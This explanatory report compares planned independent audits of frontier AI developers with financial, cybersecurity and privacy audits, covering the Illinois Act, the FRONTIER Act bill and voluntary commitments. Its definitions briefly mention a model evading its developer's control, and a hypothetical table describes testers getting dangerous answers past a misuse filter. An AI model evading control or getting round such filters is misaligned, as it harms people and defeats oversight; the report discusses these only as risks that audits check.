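# How independent AI audits differ from financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits

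## What financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits check, and how

In an audit, a qualified party compares a company's claims, records or practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Large companies pay for several kinds. Accountants check their financial statements on behalf of investors, security assessors check their defences on behalf of business customers, and privacy assessors check how they handle personal data, often because a regulator has ordered it. In 2026, laws, bills and voluntary agreements began to ask developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for independent audits too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the new practice as work by outsiders who have "deep, secure access to non-public information". They rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and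 measure its systems and conduct against the standards that apply. AI auditing takes much of its vocabulary and some of its methods from the older kinds of audit.

### The parts of an audit

The accounting profession has defined in some detail what an audit consists of. The *Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2020), which Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) based on an international text, lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. The three parties are the company responsible for the subject matter, the auditor, and the people who will use the report. The company may be one of those users but not the only one. Two of the parties can belong to the same organisation. *The five elements*, published by the British accountants' institute ICAEW, gives the example of managers who run an operation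 and a board that answers for the organisation as a whole.

The subject matter can be almost anything an auditor can identify and measure consistently, such as a company's financial position, its greenhouse gas emissions, how its computer systems work, or its compliance with a law. Criteria are the standards used to measure the subject matter. For example, a company's accountants apply accounting standards to its financial position to produce financial statements, and the auditor then gathers evidence on whether those statements contain a serious error. The AUASB calls this an attestation engagement, because the company makes a claim and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor also measures the subject matter.

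The AUASB considers criteria suitable if they are relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to omit nothing that would change those decisions, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable. Two sets of suitable criteria can still give different results. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months, and the same shop could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Auditors presume that relevant criteria are suitable when they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body that follows an open process. Criteria written for a particular audit need more scrutiny before the work starts.

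The auditor, not the client, decides which procedures to carry out and how extensive they should be, and remains solely responsible for the conclusion even when relying on an outside expert. This distinguishes an audit from two similar services. A consultant works to a scope agreed with the client, normally for the client's benefit alone. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the practitioner performs tests agreed in advance with the client and reports the factual findings, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

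### Assurance, materiality and controls

Accountants use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence an audit's conclusion carries. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves more risk, and the auditor reports only whether they found anything that suggests a serious error. It can range from slightly more than a trivial gain in users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. According to the AUASB, reasonable assurance may be the only level worth having when a wrong conclusion would hurt users badly enough. The AUASB also says that an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

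For historical financial information, accountants reserve the word "audit" for reasonable assurance engagements and call limited assurance engagements reviews. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) sets out this convention. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for examinations at four levels of assurance.

Auditors look only for material errors, meaning those large or sensitive enough to matter to the people relying on the report. For companies listed in the United States, the rules on materiality come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to set standards for these companies' auditors and inspect their work. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* adopts the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have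 viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. When planning the audit, the auditor must express materiality as a specific sum of money. The auditor then sets a smaller sum, the tolerable misstatement, for each account, because several modest errors can add up to a material one. If materiality for the whole company were $10 million, for instance, the auditor might tolerate $6 million in the inventory account. Sensitive matters can justify a lower figure, since a small payment that involves a conflict of interest may trouble investors more than a much larger depreciation error. Still, because financial errors are measured in money, the auditor can add together errors from quite different parts of the business.

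Much of the work concerns controls, the procedures and mechanisms a company uses to prevent or detect failures. For example, a company may require a second employee to approve any payment above $50,000. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing such controls, requires auditors to test both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control has design effectiveness if it would do its job when competent people with the right authority run it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people do run it that way. If the payment rule exempts transfers to subsidiaries, and a dishonest manager could use a subsidiary to move money out, the design is faulty even if staff always follow the rule. Without the exemption, the design may be sound, but the control still fails in operation if the second employee approves every payment without reading it.

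### How a financial statement audit works

The auditor begins by assessing risk, looking for the places where misstatements could do the most damage. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that misstatements can come from arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules or fraud. Starting from the financial statements, the auditor picks out the accounts that are large, complex or easy to manipulate, then identifies the assertions the company is making about each one, often implicitly: that the assets exist, the records are complete, the values are right and the company owns what it lists. At this stage the auditor often does a walkthrough, following a single transaction, such as a sale, from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records. The auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff and questions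 them at each important point.

Auditors next test controls. The PCAOB ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Since a control may operate thousands of times a year, auditors usually test a sample. In an example from the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, an auditor is willing to rely on a control if staff deviate from it no more than 5% of the time. If a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may accept the control. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of relying on the control is too high.

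If a control's true deviation rate were 5%, the chance of drawing 60 clean items in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean sample is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Two deviations in 60 are much weaker evidence. The observed rate is only 3.3%, but a control with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time. This reasoning depends on every item having a chance of selection and on all the items being instances of the same procedure.

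The auditor also tests the numbers directly, in what accountants call substantive tests. In analytical tests, the auditor compares a figure with an estimate based on other data, such as a hotel's revenue with an estimate based on its room count and occupancy. In tests of details, the auditor checks individual transactions and balances against invoices, shipping records and bank statements, or writes to customers to confirm what they owe. When auditors test only a sample, they use the errors they find to estimate the error in the whole population. In another of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements totaling $3,000, and projects a total overstatement of $60,000.

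Which records an auditor samples from matters as much as how many they sample. An auditor looking for unrecorded debts will not find them by sampling the recorded ones, however many they check. They need to start from a source that would include the missing items, such as payments the company made after the year ended, and trace those back to the books. The PCAOB treats choosing an unsuitable test as a separate kind of risk, which a larger sample does not reduce.

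At the end, the auditor adds up the known and projected errors, weighs them against materiality, and issues an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the statements present the company's position fairly in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter, and an adverse opinion means the statements do not present the company's position fairly. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims an opinion.

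### The audit risk model

How much testing is enough? Auditors reason about this with a model that divides the risk of missing a material error into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the likelihood that a material error arises, before considering controls. Control risk is the likelihood that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the likelihood that the auditor's procedures then miss it. The first two depend on the company, so the auditor can assess them but not change them. The auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better testing. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* states that the higher the risk of a material misstatement, the lower the detection risk has to be.

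Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% risk that a material error in some account goes unnoticed. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 100%. Having tested the controls, the auditor judges that they would stop such an error about half the time, so control risk is 50%. Then

detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

and the auditor must plan tests that would miss a material error no more than one time in ten. Had the controls been worthless, the figure would have been 5%, and the samples correspondingly larger. With control risk at 10%, it would have been 50%, and fairly light testing would do.

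An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard splits detection risk between analytical procedures and tests of details. If, in the same case, the analytical procedures would miss an error 30% of the time, the auditor can accept a risk of about 33% that the tests of details will miss it too, since 100% × 50% × 30% × 33% is roughly 5%. The factors are multiplied because each is conditional on the failure of the ones before it.

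The model is less precise than it looks, because its inputs are professional judgements. Nobody has measured that the controls fail exactly half the time, for example, and the PCAOB presents the model as an aid to planning rather than a complete formula. But auditors base these judgements on having seen the controls run many times and knowing roughly what errors in such accounts look like, and they can revise the estimates when a sample turns up more mistakes than expected. The model is also useful because it requires an auditor who finds weak controls to make up for them with more testing.

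### The separate opinion on internal control

Auditors of larger listed companies in the United States give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting as well as one on the accounts. These controls are meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. The auditor performs both audits together, and one test of a control can serve both, but each audit has its own conclusion. Under the PCAOB's standard, a single material weakness makes internal control ineffective. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement. A company can therefore fail the audit of its controls even if its published accounts are accurate, since they may be accurate only because the company was lucky or because the auditor caught an error that its own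 staff should have caught.

The opinion applies to the last day of the company's financial year. The auditor and management must use the same recognised control framework. The auditor varies the tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. If the company restricts the scope of the work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed exempting more companies from this second opinion. In a comment letter on the proposal, the law professor Georgiev (2026) wrote that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis could forgo the auditor's attestation. The SEC had not adopted the change by the end of October.

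The PCAOB is changing as well. In June, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp the inspection of audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed to rescind some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that would have required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It continues to do enforcement work, and a reorganisation in November included units for global audit networks and international work (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The auditing standards described above remain in force, with minor amendments to two of them due on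 December 15, 2026.

### Cybersecurity: SOC 2, ISO 27001 and penetration tests

A bank that keeps its data with a cloud provider wants to know that the provider is secure, but the provider cannot let every customer send in inspectors. In the United States, the usual solution is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The provider describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm then examines the assertion and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. Every SOC 2 report covers the security criteria, and the provider can choose to add those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

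In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is fair and its controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. If a company promises to cut off departing employees' accounts within a day, the accountant would look at the procedure and perhaps one example of it for a Type 1 report. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would get a list of everyone who left during the period, draw a sample, and compare each departure date with the system's record of when access ended.

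SOC 2 criteria set out what a company has to achieve, but the company chooses its own controls. Two companies with clean SOC 2 reports may therefore protect themselves in very different ways, and a customer has to check which systems the report covers and which exceptions the accountant found. Companies can normally share the report only with customers and others who know enough to interpret it.

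ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation identifies and deals with its security risks. The company defines the scope, assesses its risks, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and why it leaves out any others. A certification body, which answers to a national accreditation body, then audits in two stages, first checking the documents and the company's readiness, then whether the system works in practice. Serious departures from the standard, known as major nonconformities, block certification until the company corrects them. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate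 expires. Since the end of October 2025, valid certificates have had to refer to the 2022 edition. Certification shows that the company manages security in an orderly way, but does not establish that an attacker could not get in.

In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems under agreed rules, which fix the targets, the permitted methods and the time available. The testers then report the weaknesses they managed to exploit. This is not an audit in the accountants' sense, because the client sets the limits and the testers usually give no opinion on whether the systems meet set criteria. If the attack fails, that shows only that these testers could not break in within the time allowed, for example two weeks. Companies still commission penetration tests alongside SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work, and auditors accept them as evidence that a company looks for its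 own vulnerabilities.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. But they found little evidence that outside assurance covered how developers govern themselves or whether developers follow their own safety rules.

### Privacy: orders, impact assessments and California's new rules

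Privacy has no single equivalent of the financial audit. The closest in the United States is the assessment required by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. When the FTC settles a privacy or data security case, its order commonly requires the company to run a privacy or security programme for twenty years and to hire an independent assessor who reports every two years. Using the order and the company's programme as criteria, the assessor must determine whether the required safeguards are in place, judge how effective they are, and identify gaps. Recent orders bar findings that rest mainly on management's assertions, and they let the FTC approve or reject the company's choice of assessor. Facebook has been under such an order since 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order, and to accept a stricter one.

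Under Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a client must allow audits and inspections by the client or an auditor the client appoints. In practice, many clients accept a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead of an on-site audit. Article 58 also lets national data protection authorities conduct their own audits.

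Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures it will take against those risks. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the authority before going ahead. The organisation therefore has to judge in advance whether a risk is acceptable, which financial auditors rarely have to do. But it carries out the assessment itself, and the GDPR does not require an independent party to check the result.

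California has adopted both instruments, in regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026. The cybersecurity audit applies to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also applies to those with revenue above about $26.6 million that, in a year, handle the data of 250,000 or more consumers or households, or the sensitive data of 50,000 or more consumers. Businesses with revenue over $100 million must complete their first audit report by April 1, 2028, those between $50 million and $100 million by April 1, 2029, and smaller ones by April 1, 2030. Audits are then annual. The auditor may be an employee, but must be objective and must not report to the people who run the cybersecurity programme. As in the FTC's orders, findings may not rest primarily on management's assertions. The business sends the state's privacy agency a certificate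 that it has completed the audit, not the audit report.

The California risk assessment resembles the European one. A business must weigh the benefits against the risks to consumers' privacy before it sells personal information, processes sensitive data or uses automated technology for significant decisions about people. Businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

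### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Each law sets its own threshold, often based on the amount of computation used in training. A developer's safety framework is its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage. A typical framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful actions that a model takes on its own. For each danger, the developer sets capability thresholds, describes how it will test whether a model has reached them, and commits to particular protections if one has. Gomez and colleagues report that recent models crossed thresholds related to weapons development and that their developers strengthened protections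 in response. Mitigations are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring, and limiting who has access. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model to the public. Employees can misuse such a model, outsiders can steal it, and it can take harmful actions itself, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, not only its released products.

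## What an AI audit measures a company against

The criteria for a financial audit come from outside the company. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards, and companies have to follow them even if they disagree with them. SOC 2 combines outside criteria with controls that the company chooses. Most of the AI audits that legislators have required or proposed test a developer mainly against a safety framework that the developer writes itself.

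Two developers could therefore pass while following quite different rules. One might promise to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and the other might promise to test a new model only if it is much larger than its previous one. An auditor who finds that both kept their promises will report the same result, and readers will have to compare the companies' frameworks to learn which one took more care.

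### Cooley's three differences

In a July 2026 guide to a new Illinois law on AI safety, the law firm Cooley named three ways AI audits differ from the financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits its clients already know. The developer has to support with evidence its judgements about how safe its models are and what catastrophic risks they pose. The audit examines the company's internal governance and its decisions to deploy models. The developer also has to show that its mitigations actually work.

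Cooley, which advises technology companies on regulation, warned developers in its guide to preparing for an audit that audit reports could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It suggested that they review the role of legal privilege in the process. Cooley has some interest in presenting these audits as new because it sells advice on them. But it also wrote that the Illinois requirement may be less unusual than it looks, since the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits of how they handle risks to society.

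All three differences concern what an auditor examines, which depends on the criteria. Suppose a framework states that a safety committee must judge a model's risk acceptable before release. An auditor who applies only the framework can check that the committee met, saw the test results and recorded a judgement. The auditor doesn't have to assess whether the judgement was right unless another criterion requires it. Cooley's list fits an audit with demanding criteria better than it fits the audit Illinois adopted.

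### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,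 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, engaging in conduct that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its response to safety incidents. The developer decides most of what the framework says about these subjects. For example, it must define capability thresholds, but it chooses how high to set them. It must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deploying a model,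 but the Act sets no test of adequacy. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the Act lets it decide how to do so.

Under the Act's text, the auditor examines compliance only with Section 10, although Cooley's guide describes the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 requires a company to follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company that had punished a whistleblower, unless the company's framework also covered such conduct.

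The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out the work and given them enough authority. The rest of the required contents are the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the personnel, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

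This resembles a financial auditor's report, with "substantially" in place of "in all material respects". But the Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", and deviations from a framework can't be added up in a common unit like money. Suppose a developer publishes one report nine days late and skips one of its twelve promised tests. If the missing test was the only one that covered biological weapons, most people would call it material, but the auditor would have no rule for deciding this. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use such standards to plan, sample and document an audit, but the standards were not written to settle which safety tests matter most.

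Under its text, the Illinois law takes effect in two stages. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 1, 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028, or, for the audit, 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Summaries of the law differ on these dates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives an effective date of January 1, 2027, with audits starting a year later. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes two stages, with most provisions in the first, while Cooley gives January 1, 2028 as the effective date. Latham dates the signing to July 7, but Wilson Sonsini and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) give July 6. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*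 supports July 6, since it reported that the governor signed on a Monday.

The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that hires its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish a report until 2029.

### Laws and codes without an audit duty

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the law firms Cooley and Latham & Watkins, neither law has an equivalent of the Illinois requirement for an independent compliance audit. A California developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but no independent party has to confirm that it followed the rest of its framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for a breach, but would first have to find out about it,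 for example from a whistleblower or a published incident.

The European Union relies more on outside testing. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The evaluators report on what the model can do but don't give an opinion on whether the company kept to its framework.

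Unlike the Illinois Act, the Code distinguishes between whether signatories have adhered to their framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. Signatories must review both at least once a year. They do these reviews themselves, as organisations do with data protection impact assessments under the GDPR.

### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its framework or the law requires. An adequacy assessment checks whether what the company does is enough to keep risk acceptable. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its co-sponsors. It would require large AI developers to undergo compliance audits by outsiders, and the largest to undergo outside adequacy assessments as well.

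A developer would count as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover companies that spend heavily but sell little, which the Illinois revenue threshold leaves out. Under section 4(c), each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to examine compliance with its framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, including the "substantially complied" standard and the assessment of internal controls.

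However, the developer's framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements. Section 3(b) instructs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue them within 180 days of the bill becoming law and to review them every year. Specific requirements, such as testing models with the same tools customers have, would bring the arrangement closer to SOC 2. If the requirements only repeated the bill's list of subjects, developers would write the standard for their own audits almost as freely as in Illinois.

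The second tier would cover "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the same 36 months. Under section 5, they would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, list any deficiencies and recommend corrections.

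The criteria for this second review come partly from the reviewer. An organisation applying for a licence would propose benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Two licensed IVOs could still use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same model, and accountants would consider the criteria less reliable for that reason. The bill allows some inconsistency so that assessors can change their methods as models change.

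An unfavourable assessment would have limited direct consequences. Section 5 sets no penalty for one, and a developer would not need a favourable assessment before releasing a model. After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is adequate. Failing to respond, or misrepresenting the response, could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend or restrict the model. For less serious findings, the pressure on the developer would come mainly from having to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. By contrast, a developer that broke a promise in its own framework would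 violate section 4 and could be penalised directly.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office says the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including third-party auditing. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill after July 23, 2026, when the House received it and referred it to two committees. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

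### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An adequacy assessment needs a definition of "enough". The FRONTIER Act bill sets the standard at "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. One natural way to apply this is to compare expected values:

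expected benefit = the sum of (probability × size) over the model's possible benefits

expected harm = the sum of (probability × size) over the possible catastrophes

and to call the mitigation acceptable if the first figure is larger. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits next year, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, and the model passes easily. At a probability of 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the model would fail.

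The bill does not prescribe this calculation or specify whose benefits count, over what period, or how to weigh deaths against commercial gains. An assessor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes because a society cannot recover from some of them, and still meet the definition's requirement to consider probability and magnitude.

Taken literally, the test also compares only total expected benefits with total expected harm. Suppose a model has $20 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, and its developer could halve the harm by spending $50 million on a better misuse filter. The model passes even without the filter. A different rule, common in workplace safety law, requires a company to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Under the bill's test, a very useful model can pass with more risk than a less useful one, and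 the developer has less reason to look for cheap safety improvements once the model has passed.

In California's privacy risk assessments, the business weighs the risks against the benefits itself, and the likely harms are smaller and more familiar. The bill would have an outside organisation give an opinion on that balance for events that have mostly never happened.

### How a developer can pass one review and fail the other

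A hypothetical developer's framework contains four promises about biological weapons. Before releasing a new model, its staff run every test, record the results correctly and apply the rules as written. A compliance auditor and an IVO then both examine the release.

| Promise in the framework | What the compliance auditor finds | What the IVO finds |
|---|---|---|
| Run three tests of biological knowledge before release | Staff ran all three, eleven days before release | The tests gave the model no web search, which customers have |
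| Add strict protections if the model scores 80% or more at solving laboratory problems | The model scored 71%, and the records are accurate | With web search it scores 86%, and the company has no evidence that danger starts at 80% |
| Apply the standard misuse filter to any model below the threshold | The filter was running on the day of release | Testers got dangerous answers past it in 40 of 100 attempts |
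| Have a safety committee review the results before release | The minutes record a two-hour review and a vote | The committee saw no estimate of how likely or how severe an attack would be |

The compliance auditor reports that the developer substantially complied, because it kept all four promises. An auditor who failed the developer because they thought the 80% threshold was too high would replace the agreed criteria with a personal opinion.

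The IVO starts from the level of risk. It expects the model to bring $6 billion in benefits over the next year, and accepts the developer's estimate that a successful attack could do $10 trillion in damage. From its own tests, the developer had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model would contribute to such an attack, for an expected harm of $1 billion. After seeing the model score 86% and the filter fail, the IVO puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which raises expected harm to $10 billion. Because this exceeds the benefits, the IVO reports that the mitigations are inadequate. It recommends testing with web search, a lower threshold and a better filter. If those changes brought the chance down to 1 in 5,000, expected harm would fall to $2 billion and the model would pass.

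The two conclusions are compatible. In accountants' terms, the compliance auditor found that the controls operated as designed, and the IVO found that the design was faulty. A financial auditor checking a payment rule examines both its design and its operation, because the rule has to serve a purpose set from outside the company, which is to keep material errors out of the accounts. An auditor who has only the developer's framework can check whether staff followed the 80% rule, but has no outside objective for judging whether 80% is the right number.

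A developer could also fail the compliance audit but pass the adequacy assessment, for example if it skipped two of its promised tests on a model that turned out to be harmless. An assessor might still reasonably worry about what the company will skip next time.

A real assessor's numbers would be much less tidy than the ones in this example. The result depends on whether 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 is the right estimate, and nobody can settle that by counting past attacks. A compliance audit is easier to carry out, and its conclusion is easier to defend, partly because the auditor doesn't have to choose between such estimates.

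### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the accord included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord also covered internal controls and board oversight.

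The accord set no dates, but in early December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

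If the companies keep to this schedule, they will hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. But they could hire them before the audit criteria are written, because the internal standards are due a month after the hiring deadline. Accountants are supposed to decide whether the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement. An auditor hired early might press for clear, testable standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking the company against the auditor's own work.

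The standards due in January are also internal, so each company could adopt different ones. Some variation would make sense because Nvidia mainly sells chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly develop models. But if developers that compete directly used separate standards, the six audits would be hard to compare.

### What happened with privacy assessments

Regulators have tried this kind of arrangement before. Under the FTC's 2012 order, Facebook designed its own privacy programme to suit its size and activities. The outside assessor had to describe the company's privacy controls, explain why they were appropriate, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that the programme protected users' information.

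In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray examined how such orders worked in practice. She found that politicians, journalists and sometimes officials spoke of "audits", while the orders called for "assessments", which demanded less. The company could describe its programme and assert that the controls worked, and the assessor could state its conclusion in terms of that assertion. Readers of the heavily redacted public reports often could not tell what the assessor had tested independently.

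Facebook's privacy assessments show what such a report can miss. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the two years up to February 2017 and concluded, based on the privacy programme described by Facebook's management, that the company's privacy controls were operating effectively. In December 2015, within that period, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed data on Facebook users to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. In 2018, Facebook publicly estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have been affected. Most of the data was collected before the assessment period began, so the assessor was not examining the controls at the time they failed. But the report gave readers little reason to suspect that Facebook's control over outside apps had been so weak, or that the company was still dealing with the results.

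In the Facebook case, the company had largely defined the programme that the assessor measured it against, and the assessor could rely heavily on the company's assertions. The FTC's 2019 order partly corrected both weaknesses. It specified more of the safeguards Facebook had to adopt, including privacy reviews of new products, and barred the assessor from basing findings primarily on management's assertions.

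The Illinois Act only partly addresses the second weakness. It entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The FRONTIER Act bill would add access to personnel and systems. Neither explicitly bars auditors from relying on management's assertions, as the FTC does, though the reference to accepted auditing standards may have much the same effect. The Illinois Act stays close to the 2012 order on the first weakness.

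### The case for letting developers write the yardstick

One argument for self-written frameworks is that they turn promises into obligations. Until recently, a developer that announced it would not release a model without certain tests could change its mind and face only some bad publicity. In Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework will risk a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, depending on the severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The audit makes a lawsuit more feasible because the auditor must describe material deviations in a report that the developer has to send to the attorney general, with redactions.

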